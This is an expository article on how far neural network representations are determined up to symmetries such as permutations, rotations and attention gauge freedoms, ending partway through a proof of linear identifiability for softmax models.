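# Identifiability of neural network representations up to symmetry, and whether symmetry breaking explains concept formation

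## Representations, symmetries and concepts: what the question means

The identifiability of a neural network's representations is the extent to which the network's behaviour or training determines its internal numbers. The topic belongs to the mathematics of machine learning, but much of the interest in it comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations and not just its outputs. Researchers in that field make claims such as "this neuron detects dogs" or "this direction stands for refusal". Often one can change a network's internal numbers a great deal without changing its output, so a claim about one set of numbers may fail for another set that produces the same output. A transformation that leaves a specified property unchanged is called a *symmetry*. Some researchers propose that the loss of symmetry explains why networks seem to hold separate concepts.

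### Layers, neurons and directions

A network is a chain of functions called layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and then applies a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures error.

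A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input, and the vector of these numbers is the layer's *representation* of that input. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) arranges representations in a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. Each row is a point in the representation space, which has one dimension per neuron.

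A *neuron* is a coordinate axis of the representation space. A *direction* is any vector v of length one, and the projection v·h measures how far a representation h extends along it. Every neuron is a direction, but a layer of two neurons has infinitely many directions. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have therefore shifted towards directions and other geometric structures. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) finds that the word "feature" is still used for single neurons, directions, entries in a learned dictionary of directions, and parts of circuits (subnetworks that carry out a task).

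### One function, many representations

The simplest network in which the trouble appears has two layers and no activation function, so that f(x) = W₂W₁x. Its first-layer representation is h = W₁x. Let R be a rotation matrix and R⁻¹ the rotation that undoes it. Then

f(x) = W₂W₁x = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x.

The right-hand side is a network with different weights and a rotated representation, Rh, but it gives the same output for every input. Suppose W₁ has rows (2, 1) and (1, −2), W₂ is the single row (1, 2), and R has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 53 degrees. The new first layer RW₁ has rows (0.4, 2.2) and (2.2, −0.4), and the new second layer W₂R⁻¹ is (−1, 2). Two inputs, a and b, show the effect.

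| | Input a = (2, 1) | Input b = (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Rotated representation | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Output of either network | 5 | 10 |

Anyone inspecting the original network would label neuron 1 "detects a" and neuron 2 "detects b". In the rotated network both neurons respond to both inputs, so these labels no longer apply. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) uses the same kind of network to conclude that a single neuron could represent any feature. The rotation still preserves the length of each representation, which is 5, and the right angle between them. Projecting the rotated representations onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 5 for a and 0 for b, the same values neuron 1 gave in the original network.

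The two representations do not have to stay at right angles. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that any invertible matrix can replace R in a linear network. For example, the shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the original representations into (5, 0) and (5, 5), which are 45 degrees apart, and a second layer of (1, 1) still gives 5 and 10. A symmetry that changes the weights or representations but leaves the function unchanged is a *redundancy*, which physicists call a gauge symmetry.

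An activation function removes most of this freedom. With ReLU between the two layers, the original network still gives 5 and 10, since its representations contain no negative numbers. In the rotated network, ReLU turns (−4, 3) into (0, 3), and the output for b drops from 10 to 6. This happens because ReLU is not *equivariant* under the rotation. An activation function σ is equivariant under R if transforming its input by R transforms its output in the same way, so that σ(Rh) = Rσ(h) for every h. ReLU is equivariant when R only swaps neurons, but not for most rotations.

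Brown and colleagues tested whether retraining could compensate for the damage, using a small image classifier with 92% accuracy. They multiplied a layer's values, just before the activation function, by a random rotation matrix, froze that layer and retrained all the later ones, then repeated the process up the network. The later layers could not undo the rotations, and the error rose about as much as when the frozen layers held random, untrained weights.

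### Groups of transformations

Symmetries can be collected into a *group*, a set of transformations in which doing one member after another gives a member, doing nothing counts as a member, and every member can be undone by a member. Zhao and colleagues give the example of an equilateral triangle, which has six symmetries: three rotations (one by zero degrees) and three reflections. The following groups matter for a layer of n neurons.

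| Group | What it does | The point (3, 4) may become | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutations | reorders the neurons | (4, 3) | n! |
| Sign flips | reverses the sign of some neurons | (−3, 4) | 2ⁿ |
| Signed permutations | reorders and reverses signs | (−4, 3) | 2ⁿ × n! |
| Orthogonal maps | rotates and reflects | (5, 0) | infinitely many |
| Positive rescalings | multiplies each neuron by its own positive number | (6, 2) | infinitely many |
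| Invertible linear maps | applies any matrix that has an inverse | (7, 4) | infinitely many |

Permutations and sign flips are both signed permutations, which are all orthogonal maps, which are in turn all invertible linear maps. Rotations alone don't include every permutation, because swapping two axes is a reflection. Rescalings are also invertible linear maps, but they change lengths, so none except the identity is orthogonal. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) points out that orthogonal maps preserve scalar products and distances between representations. Invertible linear maps in general preserve neither. The larger the group of redundancies, the fewer statements about a representation hold for every equivalent network.

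Besides differing in size, symmetry groups can be discrete or continuous. Permutations and sign flips form discrete groups because two neurons can't be slightly swapped, nor a sign slightly flipped. Two neurons, for example, have exactly eight signed permutations. Rotations form a continuous group because they can be arbitrarily small. The proposed link between symmetry and concepts depends on this distinction.

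### Identifiability and its two forms

A representation is *identifiable up to a group* if any two solutions that fit equally well differ only by a transformation in that group. Joshi and colleagues describe the general situation in terms of equivalence classes, where the available evidence determines which class of hypotheses is right but cannot distinguish between the hypotheses in it. In the linear network above, the function determines the representation up to invertible linear maps at best.

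In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) argue that the literature has used "identifiability" for two properties. Let H be a group, and let f and f′ be the maps from inputs to representations learned in two training runs that both reach the lowest possible expected loss. *Statistical identifiability* up to H means that for every such pair there is an h in H with f = h∘f′, where ∘ means "applied after". Independent runs therefore agree up to a transformation in H. *Structural identifiability* up to H relates the representation to the unobserved factors u that generated the data, such as the position and size of an object in a picture. It requires that for every such f there is an h in H with h∘f = u. Nelson and colleagues also define approximate versions, which replace exact equality with a distance of at most ε.

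Bathroom scales illustrate the difference between statistical and structural identifiability. Suppose that all the scales from one factory agree with one another, except that some show kilograms and some show pounds. Their readings are then statistically identifiable up to rescaling. Now suppose that the spring in every scale stiffens under load, so that the readings for heavy people are too low. The scales still agree as well as before, but no constant factor converts their readings into true weights, so structural identifiability up to rescaling fails. Nelson and colleagues give a similar textbook example, in which people fit a straight line to data from a curve. With enough data they all get the same slope, even though no straight line matches the curve.

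Structural identifiability is the stronger property. If h∘f = u and h′∘f′ = u, then f = h⁻¹∘h′∘f′, and h⁻¹∘h′ belongs to H because H is a group. Networks that all recover the truth therefore agree up to a transformation in H, but such agreement does not prove that any of them has recovered the truth.

### Three things that people call a concept

Philosophers disagree about what concepts are, and Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts instead from what concepts do. A concept applies to some things and not to others, as "metro" applies to the systems in Munich and London. It also enables its owner to perform tasks. For example, a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, whether or not people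 have a name for it. This definition raises the question of what in a network could be distinct. Researchers use three candidates, which may not coincide.

In one sense, a concept is a cluster of representations. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) groups the representations that the language model BERT assigns to words in context and treats each group as a candidate concept. The groups include names of ice-hockey teams, verbs in the first person singular and words that begin with "anti". Clusters are discrete if many representations lie near a few centres and few lie in between. Grouping the representations does not by itself show that they are distributed this way. The method in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (2026) assigns each encoded representation to the nearest of K learned code vectors, so it would also divide a perfectly even cloud of representations into K pieces.

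Real representations can fall between a smooth continuum and separate clumps. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, Cacioli (2026) measured distances between the representations of numerals in six language models. In every primary layer of every model, a formula combining smooth numerical distance with an extra jump where the number of digits changes, as between 9 and 10, fitted better than smooth distance alone. In three of the model families, the jump appeared even though the models could not report which category a number belonged to. Such uneven spacing is evidence about geometry, but it is little evidence about whether the model has the category in any richer sense.

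People also use "concept" for a direction v whose projection v·h tracks a property, such as how positive a review is. Such concepts can be discrete in two ways. The projections may cluster around values for "absent" and "present" instead of filling the range between them. Or only a few isolated directions may track properties, while neighbouring directions do markedly worse. A network could easily have one kind of discreteness without the other. For example, an isolated direction that tracks temperature would still have continuous values.

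A direction can track a property without affecting anything. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, activations in some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. A more demanding idea of a concept is therefore a unit that the network's later computation uses. According to Freiesleben, a part of a model that represents a concept must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

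In the rotated network from earlier, deleting the component of each representation along (0.6, 0.8) reduces the output for input a from 5 to 0 and leaves the output for b at 10. Deleting neuron 1 instead changes the outputs to 8 for a and 6 for b. So the direction passes Freiesleben's test for "detects a", but the neuron does not. In large networks a null result is harder to interpret because, as Barez and colleagues warn, a redundant copy elsewhere may preserve the behaviour.

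A used unit would be discrete if small changes to the representation made almost no difference to the output except across some boundary, where they made a large difference. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) reports this pattern in language models. As activations in the residual stream (the running vector that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to) were moved gradually from one prompt's values to another's, the output typically crossed a single boundary. Models with random weights had no regions of stable output, and the boundaries sharpened with training and with model size. This kind of discreteness does not require the representations to form clusters, since later layers can respond in steps to a representation that varies smoothly.

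### The two questions

Symmetry matters here because in a perfectly rotation-symmetric setting, no direction is more likely than any other to represent a concept. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, proposes that ordinary activation functions make some directions special. These functions are equivariant under permutations but not under rotations, so they treat some directions differently from the rest, and representations tend to gather around the symmetric pattern those directions form. Symmetry can also break without a built-in preference, when training settles into one of many equally good states. But the discreteness may instead come from the data, since words, species and digit counts are already separate before training. Bird notes that a network with fully rotation-symmetric functions can still form clusters if the task requires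 them. To support the symmetry account, an experiment therefore has to show discrete structure that follows the symmetry and not merely the data.

The remaining questions are which properties of a network's representations stay fixed once we allow for redundancy, and in which of the three senses, if any, symmetry breaking explains discrete concepts.

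## Which changes leave a network's function exactly the same

If the activation function σ is equivariant under an invertible matrix g, the second layer can undo the change that g makes to the first. More generally, it is enough that σ(gz) = ρ(g)σ(z), where ρ(g) is an invertible matrix that may differ from g. Replacing W₁ by gW₁ and W₂ by W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ then gives

W₂ρ(g)⁻¹σ(gW₁x) = W₂ρ(g)⁻¹ρ(g)σ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x).

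Zhao and colleagues derive several of the known redundancies of hidden layers from this identity.

### Hidden layers

If every neuron in a layer has the same activation function, swapping two of them along with their weights doesn't change the network's output. Swapping two rows of W₁ swaps two activations, and swapping the matching columns of W₂ restores the output.

The activation function tanh, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, also allows sign flips, since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 contributes 3 tanh(2x), which equals −3 tanh(−2x), so changing the weights to −2 and −3 leaves the network's function the same.

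Flipping the signs of a ReLU neuron's input and output weights generally changes the network's function. But we can multiply the input weights by any positive c and divide the output weights by c, because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z). For example, a neuron with input weight 2, output weight 3 and no bias has an activation of 2 when x = 1, so it contributes 6 to the output. If we double the input weight to 4 and halve the output weight to 1.5, the activation doubles to 4 and the contribution is still 6. If the neuron has a bias, a constant it adds before applying ReLU, we must multiply the bias by c too (Stock and Gribonval, 2021, *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*).

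Many current language models use gated hidden layers, in which each activation is a product σ(p)·u of two numbers that the layer computes from its input. The function σ is SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Reordering the neurons still leaves the network's function the same, as does multiplying u by any non-zero number and dividing the neuron's output weights by that number. Rotating the activations generally changes the function, for two reasons given in *Gauge Quant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026). SiLU, like ReLU, does not commute with most rotations, and neither does multiplying two vectors coordinate by coordinate. To rotate these activations, Bento and Seabra had to leave an extra matrix multiplication in the running network, which added 3.2–5.1% to the block's computing time.

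A classifier or language model typically ends with a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every row of the last weight matrix shifts every score by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Attention heads

Transformers move information between positions in a text through attention heads. A head multiplies the vector xᵢ at position i by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j is a score that controls how much of the value at j flows to i. A fourth matrix, W_O, maps the mixture of values back to the residual stream.

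Queries and keys affect the output only through the scores, and each score is

(W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ(W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_QᵀW_K xⱼ,

where ᵀ exchanges the rows and columns of a matrix. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace W_Q by AW_Q and W_K by (A⁻¹)ᵀW_K, and the two changes cancel. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a score of 5. The shear A with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns the query into (3, 2), its inverse transpose turns the key into (3, −2), and the score is again 9 − 4 = 5.

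This freedom does not extend to every convenient choice of weights. *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) considers setting W_Q equal to W_K, which would halve the number of parameters. The score from i to j would then always equal the score from j to i, and no position could have a negative score with itself. Most heads do not compute such functions, so no change of weights that preserves their function can make W_Q equal W_K.

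The value and output matrices have a similar freedom. Attention mixes values linearly, so if W_V is multiplied by an invertible matrix S, replacing W_O with W_O S⁻¹ cancels the change. Reordering whole heads also leaves the function unchanged. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* proves that the group of these transformations is maximal for standard attention. It counts over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a transformer with 110 million parameters. Twelve layers of twelve heads with 64 dimensions each, a common shape at that size, would give 12 × 12 × 2 × 64² = 1,179,648.

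Many language models encode a word's position with rotary position embeddings, which sharply reduce this freedom. They divide the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the word's position, with a different speed for each pair. If Θₘ is the rotation for position m, the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n becomes (Θₘq)ᵀ(Θₙk). Applying a matrix A to the queries and a compensating matrix to the keys now preserves every score only if A commutes with Θₘ for every m. Rotating a pair by a further fixed angle meets this condition because rotations in a plane commute, but mixing two pairs that turn at different speeds does not.

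The remaining rotations form a torus, with one free angle per pair. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* gives a slightly larger group, which also includes stretching a pair in the query and shrinking it by the same factor in the key. A head with 128 dimensions then has 128 redundant query-key dimensions instead of 16,384. *GaugeRoPE* (2026) treats each pair as one complex number and builds the extra angle into the query and key weights before the model runs. Where several query heads share one key head, they must all use its angle. By contrast, *Functional Equivalence in Attention* finds that the older sinusoidal encodings keep the whole symmetry group of standard attention. Rotary embeddings therefore single out particular planes in a head's query-key space, but no particular axes within a plane.

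Someone who copied a model could use these transformations to disguise its weights. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025), a paper on detecting reused models, gives a block-diagonal change to queries and keys that is compatible with rotary embeddings and preserves the attention output exactly.

### The residual stream

Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, and replace the residual stream x by Qx. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) shows what has to happen in a block F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x). Every matrix that reads from the stream becomes W_inQᵀ, and every matrix that writes to it becomes QW_out. The new block computes

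QW_out σ(W_inQᵀQx) = QW_out σ(W_in x) = QF(x).

Adding the block's output QF(x) to the stream gives Qx + QF(x) = Q(x + F(x)), so the next block also receives a rotated stream. The same holds for attention, where W_Q, W_K and W_V read from the stream and W_O writes to it. We also multiply the embeddings that place words in the stream by Q, and the final matrix that reads predictions from it by Qᵀ.

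Every layer must use the same matrix Q because the residual connection adds each layer's output to its input. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, uses a different matrix for each block, so it has to insert a correcting matrix into the residual connection.

François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, warn that a full block with LayerNorm, biases and neuron-wise nonlinearities is not invariant under arbitrary changes of basis. Of these, LayerNorm is the real obstacle. The biases and nonlinearities are harmless if the weights change along with the stream, because W_inQᵀ undoes the rotation Q before the nonlinearity acts, and one can multiply any bias that enters the stream by Q.

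Most transformers normalise the stream before each block reads it. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square, RMS(x) = √(mean of xᵢ²), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Without the gains, RMSNorm commutes with every rotation. A rotation preserves the length of x and hence RMS(x), so

Qx / RMS(Qx) = Q(x / RMS(x)).

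In the earlier example, the 53-degree rotation takes the representation (5, 0) to (3, 4), which normalises to (0.85, 1.13). Normalising first gives (1.41, 0), which rotates to the same point. The order matters if normalisation is followed by gains of 2 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. Rotating last then gives (1.70, 2.26), but rotating first gives (1.70, 1.13), because the gains stretch along particular axes and so do not commute with the rotation. *QuaRot* (2024), which rotates language models to make low-precision arithmetic more accurate, therefore first multiplies the gains into the adjacent weight matrices, which removes them from the normalisation without changing the function.

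LayerNorm, which is older than RMSNorm, also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Subtracting it from (5, 0) gives (2.5, −2.5), which rotates to (3.5, 0.5). Rotating first gives (3, 4), and subtracting the mean then gives (−0.5, 0.5). Mean subtraction removes the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), so it commutes only with orthogonal maps that send this direction to itself or its opposite. But because mean subtraction is linear, *SliceGPT* absorbs it into adjacent matrices too, which leaves a network with RMSNorm that computes the same function and can be rotated freely. The special role of (1, 1, …, 1) therefore comes from how the network is written, since the same function can be computed without it.

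The table lists the freedom that each component has.

| Component | Allowed change | Amount of freedom | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of n neurons | reorder neurons | n! orderings | 3,628,800 for n = 10 |
| Hidden tanh layer | flip signs | 2ⁿ choices | 1,024 for n = 10 |
| Hidden ReLU layer | rescale neurons | n positive numbers | 10 for n = 10 |
| Queries and keys, k dimensions | invertible map | k² numbers | 16,384 for k = 128 |
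| The same with rotary embeddings | rotate and scale each pair | k numbers | 128 for k = 128 |
| Values and outputs, k dimensions | invertible map | k² numbers | 16,384 for k = 128 |
| Residual stream, d dimensions, RMSNorm without gains | one orthogonal map | d(d − 1)/2 numbers | 8,386,560 for d = 4,096 |

These equivalences hold exactly only without rounding error. Bento and Seabra learned rotations for the value vectors and hidden activations of a small language model, Qwen-2.5 0.5B. At ordinary precision, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 9.56 with or without the rotations. When they rounded the weights to four bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotations and 27.69 without. Rounding acts on each coordinate separately, so two networks that computed the same function before rounding no longer do afterward. Some training algorithms also depend on the choice of axes, and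 *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) uses rotations to speed up training.

### From the function back to the weights

Such a list may be incomplete, since two networks might compute the same function even if no combination of the listed changes turns one into the other.

Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign flips of the hidden neurons are the only changes that preserve the function of a tanh network with one hidden layer, provided that no network with fewer hidden neurons computes the same function. A network with n hidden neurons then has exactly 2ⁿ × n! equivalent weight settings, one for each signed permutation. The condition is needed because superfluous neurons allow other changes. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can take any value, and if two neurons have identical input weights, their output weights can change as long as their sum stays the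 same.

Albertini and Sontag (1993) proved a similar result for recurrent networks, whose activations feed back into the network over time. Fefferman (1994) extended the converse to tanh networks of any depth, under conditions that almost all weights satisfy. His proof uses complex inputs. Tanh becomes infinite at certain complex values, and one can recover the architecture and weights from the arrangement of these points.

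The answer is more complicated for ReLU networks. Stock and Gribonval call a network identifiable from a set of inputs if every network with the same outputs on that set differs from it only by permutations and positive rescalings. They study this using the product of the weights along each path from input to output, which rescaling doesn't change, even in deep networks. In the earlier example, the product is 2 × 3 = 6 before rescaling and 4 × 1.5 = 6 after.

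With one hidden layer, they prove that a ReLU network is identifiable if it has no superfluous neurons and no "twins", neurons that switch on and off at the same boundary. Twins cause trouble because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so a pair of them can add up to a linear function with no trace of the boundary. For example, both of these networks compute x₁ + x₂:

ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

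ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) + ReLU(2x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂).

No permutation or rescaling turns the first network into the second, because each neuron in the first responds to a single input, while every neuron in the second responds to both.

Deeper ReLU networks can have redundancies beyond permutation and rescaling, which Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) call "hidden symmetries" in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*. For example, suppose a neuron in the second hidden layer has a negative bias and only negative input weights. The first layer's activations are never negative, so the neuron never switches on, and its output weights can be anything without changing the network's function. The neuron stays off under small changes to the weights, so this is not a rare coincidence. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick proved that if no layer is narrower than the input, some settings of the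 weights have no hidden symmetries. In their experiments with randomly initialised networks, however, hidden symmetries became more common with depth and less common with width.

Stock and Gribonval describe an algorithm by Rolnick and Kording that, in favourable cases, reconstructs a deep ReLU network from its outputs at carefully chosen inputs, up to permutation and rescaling. For such networks, the function determines the axes of the hidden layers, but not their order or scale.

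### Redundancy that depends on the data

The classical theorems assume that two networks agree on every possible input, but training data usually cover far fewer inputs. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness p in every training image. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) on these pixels all give 2p, although they would give different results on an image where the pixels differed. In general, if the inputs never vary in some direction z, adding a multiple of z to the weights changes nothing on the data. *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes this for attention weights.

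In *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (ICML, 2026), Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues investigated whether such redundancy persists in networks whose architecture rules out permutations. One can build such a network by fixing a different random subset of connections for each neuron. A layer's weights are then F + D⊙W, where F holds the fixed values, D switches the trainable weights W on or off (or scales them), and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Neurons can no longer simply swap places, because each has its own fixed connections. The researchers wanted to know whether a given neuron would then take on the same role in every training run.

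Their small example shows why it may not. Let the inputs be x = (a, εa, b, εb), which have only two degrees of freedom, a and b. Neuron 1 receives a and εb, and neuron 2 receives εa and b. If ε = 0.1, neuron 1 can recover a with a weight of 1 but needs a weight of 10 to recover b, while neuron 2 needs a weight of 10 for a and 1 for b. Training tends to favour small weights, so neuron 1 will tend to specialise in a. If ε = 1, both neurons can recover either number with a weight of 1, so they can exchange roles without larger weights, even though they are connected to different coordinates. If ε = 0, neuron 1 cannot recover b.

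The *realisation cost* of a function for a neuron is the smallest norm of trainable weights with which the neuron can compute that function on the data. Bürgin and colleagues worked out how much this cost rises when two neurons exchange roles. When the fixed weights are much larger than the trained ones, the increase in squared cost is roughly

2‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² / μ,

where vᵢ is the part of neuron i's fixed weights that lies in the subspace the inputs occupy, and μ is the average squared entry of D. Neurons are interchangeable in practice when their vectors v are close together. With m neurons, k dimensions of variation in the data and fixed weights of typical size s, the smallest gap between these vectors is with high probability at least about s√k × m^(−2/k), up to a constant. For m = 64 and s = 1 that expression is 0.02 when k = 2, 1.0 when k = 8 and 4.4 when k = 32. Low-dimensional data crowd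 the neurons together.

To test whether neurons had fixed roles, they averaged the weights of two independently trained networks without reordering the neurons. If neuron 17 has a different role in each network, the averaged network should perform badly. On synthetic data, with 64 hidden neurons and large fixed weights, training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points for k = 2, 15.7 for k = 8 and 6.1 for k = 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the drop shrinks as k increases, as predicted.

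They also trained eight pairs each of fully connected networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 (small photographs). When the fixed weights were all zero, averaging the fully connected networks failed as it did for ordinary ones, even though the architecture no longer had the permutation symmetry. Reordering the neurons before averaging helped about as much as it did for ordinary networks. With large fixed weights, averaging without reordering worked well for the fully connected networks and to some degree for the convolutional ones. The neurons' existing order was then almost the best possible match between runs.

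Large fixed weights are not necessary if the data line up with the input coordinates. In another experiment, all fixed weights were zero, and each input contained two random numbers, each copied into between one and ten of 20 coordinates. Averaging failed when each number had many copies but worked when each had only one, because a neuron not connected to that coordinate could not receive the number.

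Part of the agreement between runs is built in, since networks with large fixed weights share a large part of their weights from the start. Bürgin and colleagues also argue that such agreement has a drawback. If the trained weights are small compared with the fixed ones, a two-layer ReLU network stays close to one with random features, and they prove that it cannot approximate some targets well. Their results show how a designer can give neurons stable roles, but not that ordinary training gives neurons such roles. They also show that counting an architecture's exact symmetries can underestimate how many different representations fit the data almost equally well.

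### Deep linear networks

In linear networks, we can describe every solution exactly and see how loosely a function can constrain the hidden layer. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derived formulas for all the weights that give a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on a dataset.

Some changes preserve a network's function but are not invertible maps of its hidden layer. The network in the earlier example computes f(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ and represents the inputs a and b as (5, 0) and (0, 5). Another network computes the same function with a first layer whose rows are (1.79, −1.34) and (0, 0) and a second layer (2.24, 0). It represents a as (2.24, 0) and b as (4.47, 0), and still outputs 5 and 10. The two representations are at right angles in the first network but lie on one line through the origin in the second. No invertible matrix can map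 the first pair to the second, so here the function does not determine the representation even up to invertible linear maps.

Both networks' outputs depend on one combination of the inputs. The second network represents only that combination, while the first also represents a direction irrelevant to the task, which its second layer cancels. Braun and colleagues show that the hidden layer can carry nearly arbitrary information about irrelevant directions as long as the second layer can cancel it. To demonstrate this, they built a network that perfectly solved a task about a hierarchy of items while its hidden representations of the items formed the outline of an elephant.

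Requiring small weights removes most of this freedom. The sum of squared weights is 15 in the original network and 10 in the second, which is the minimum. Write the best linear map from inputs to outputs as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, in which U and V have orthonormal columns and S is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers. Braun and colleagues prove that the solutions with the smallest sum of squared weights are exactly

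W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where R is any matrix with orthonormal columns. All these solutions have the same lengths and angles between representations, because R cancels from every scalar product. The representation is therefore identifiable up to an orthogonal map.

Braun and colleagues then looked for practical pressures that would favour such solutions. Robustness to noise in the weights confined networks to them, but robustness to noise in the inputs and low error on new data did not. They found the same pattern in simulations of nonlinear networks. Two networks that perform equally well on new data can thus have unrelated hidden geometries, unless something else in training favours one geometry.

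Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) selects among solutions with equal loss. SGD, the standard training method, updates the weights after each small random batch of data. They model it as minimising the usual loss plus a small multiple of the expected squared length of the gradient, a known approximation to the effect of taking finite, noisy steps. This extra term causes the selection.

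The smallest example is a network with two weights and output w₂w₁x, where the task requires w₁w₂ = 6. All pairs of weights with this product have the same loss, but their penalties can differ. The gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁, so at the lowest loss the penalty is proportional to w₁² + w₂². This sum is 13 for the weights 2 and 3, and 18.25 for the weights 4 and 1.5. Its minimum is 12, which occurs when both weights equal √6 or both equal −√6.

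The argument is similar for matrices. Scaling up one layer's weights and scaling down the next layer's shrinks the first layer's gradients and enlarges the second's, so the penalty has a lowest point along each such path, where the two layers satisfy a balance equation. If both layers are d × d matrices, they have 2d² unknown weights. The required product fixes d² of them and the balance equation fixes d(d + 1)/2, which leaves d(d − 1)/2 free, the dimension of the rotation group.

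The theorem covers two deep linear networks, possibly of different widths and depths, each placed between arbitrary fixed invertible matrices. Both learn the same targets, but their inputs may differ by an invertible linear map. For example, one network may receive lengths in centimetres and the other in inches. If both minimise the loss with the gradient penalty, in the limit of a small learning rate, then every hidden layer of one matches every hidden layer of the other up to an orthogonal map, such as a rotation, and an overall scale. Scalar products between representations therefore agree up to a constant factor. The representations are statistically identifiable in this sense, whereas minimising the loss alone would allow far more freedom. Single neurons still have no fixed meaning, because a rotation can mix them.

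The result is about the minimum of the modified loss, and the proof does not show that SGD always reaches it. Ziyin and Chuang also list conditions that break the alignment. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, makes the learned representation depend on the form of the inputs, so the representations of networks that receive different versions of the data don't align. Under idealised training with infinitely small steps and no noise, W₍ᵢ₊₁₎ᵀW₍ᵢ₊₁₎ − WᵢWᵢᵀ keeps its initial value, and the final representation depends on the initial weights. Alignment also fails if the two networks learn linearly transformed versions of the labels, or if the remaining errors depend on the input, as they generally do when a model cannot fit its targets exactly. Experiments have confirmed perfect alignment in deep linear networks. For real models, Ziyin and Chuang cite scores of around 0.2 on a similarity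 measure where perfect alignment would give 1.

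## When a model's predictions determine its representation

The output of the small linear network f(x) = 4x₁ − 3x₂ depends on only one direction of its two-dimensional hidden representation, so the function only loosely determines that representation. A language model's predictions depend on its last representation along tens of thousands of directions, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. With so many directions, the predictions determine the last representation up to an invertible linear map.

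The theorems cover models in which the probability of output y given input x is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Here f(x) is the representation in the last layer before the output, and the "unembedding" g(y) is the vector that the final weight matrix holds for output y. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, show that this family includes GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers. If the final layer also adds a constant to each score, one can append a 1 to f(x) and the constant to g(y).

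Two of the redundancies described earlier apply here. The predictions stay the same if we multiply every f(x) by an invertible matrix A and every g(y) by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, as with queries and keys, or if we add the same vector to every g(y). Under a condition on the unembeddings, no other changes preserve the predictions.

### The proof

Suppose that (f, g) and (f′, g′) both have d-dimensional representations and that, on every input, (f, g) gives each output the same probability as (f′, g′) does. Choose a reference output y₀.

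1. Divide p(y|x) by p(y₀|x). The denominators cancel, and taking the logarithm gives log[p(y|x)/p(y₀|x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).
2. The two models agree on the left-hand side, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x)·(g′(y) − g′(y₀)).
3. Choose d other outputs. Make the d differences g(y) − g(y₀) the columns of a square matrix K, and do the same with g′ to get K′. The d equations from step 2 become Kᵀf(x) = K′ᵀf′(x).
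4. If K has an inverse, then f(x) = Af′(x), where A = (Kᵀ)⁻¹K′ᵀ. This matrix depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every input.
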